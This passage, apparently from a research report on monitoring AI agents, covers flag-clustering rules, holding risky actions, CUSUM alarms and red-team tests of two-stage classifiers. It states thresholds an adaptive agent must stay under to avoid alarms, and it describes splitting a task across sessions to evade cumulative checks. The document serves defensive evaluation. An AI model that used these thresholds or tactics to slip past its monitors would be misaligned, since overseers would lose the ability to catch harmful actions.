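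When false flags cluster, the monitor should wait for more flags before acting on possible minor harm. If half of all false flags are immediately followed by another flag, and 90% of flags for real harm are, two flags in a row mean only a 13% chance of harm. For the file edit, the monitor should therefore wait for six in a row. Clustering doesn't justify any waiting when the agent is about to delete the backup.

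Holding the action changes H. While the deletion is on hold, a second check allows no harm and only adds delay, so the monitor can gather more evidence before it interrupts a reviewer.

The rule considers only one further look at a time, and it needs estimates that designers may not have. The chance of harm before any looks is especially uncertain, and an agent that adapts to the monitor can make q meaningless. It is safer to estimate H from what the action can do, such as which files a command can delete, than from the agent's description of it. The argument for this rule comes from arithmetic and hospital practice, not from tests on AI agents.

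### Tests against adaptive opponents

Two-stage checking has the strongest evidence from tests against opponents who could adapt. Red-teamers in a bounty programme found five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to the earlier two-stage version of Constitutional Classifiers++, and two in 226,000 queries to a single-stage system. These rates are almost identical, but with so few vulnerabilities the true rates could differ severalfold, and the two tests used different classifiers and questions. Expert red-teamers outside the programme later found attacks on the two-stage version that worked across many questions, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. All of these opponents were people trying to get text out of a chatbot, and an agent acting on its own might behave differently.

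The evidence for holding output comes from tests on fixed or recorded material. SentGuard and StreamGuard were tested on existing benchmarks. Alfano and colleagues replayed 1,282 successful attacks, and their probe flagged 1,171 before the answer began and another 24 during it. They say it remains an open question whether the monitor is robust to a model that deliberately evades it.

The simulations of the combined single-look and CUSUM alarm include no opponent, but the bound on an agent's total score still applies, even if the agent knows every setting. With an equal split, an agent that avoids an alarm must keep each look's score at or below 3.89 and the sum over any 100 looks below about 58.

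Head starts, totals kept across sessions, and persistence requirements that shrink as possible harm grows have not had comparable tests in AI monitoring. An evaluator could start with the totals kept across sessions. A red team would split one task over as many sessions as it liked and see every alarm, and the evaluator would compare how much of the task it completed with and without those totals.
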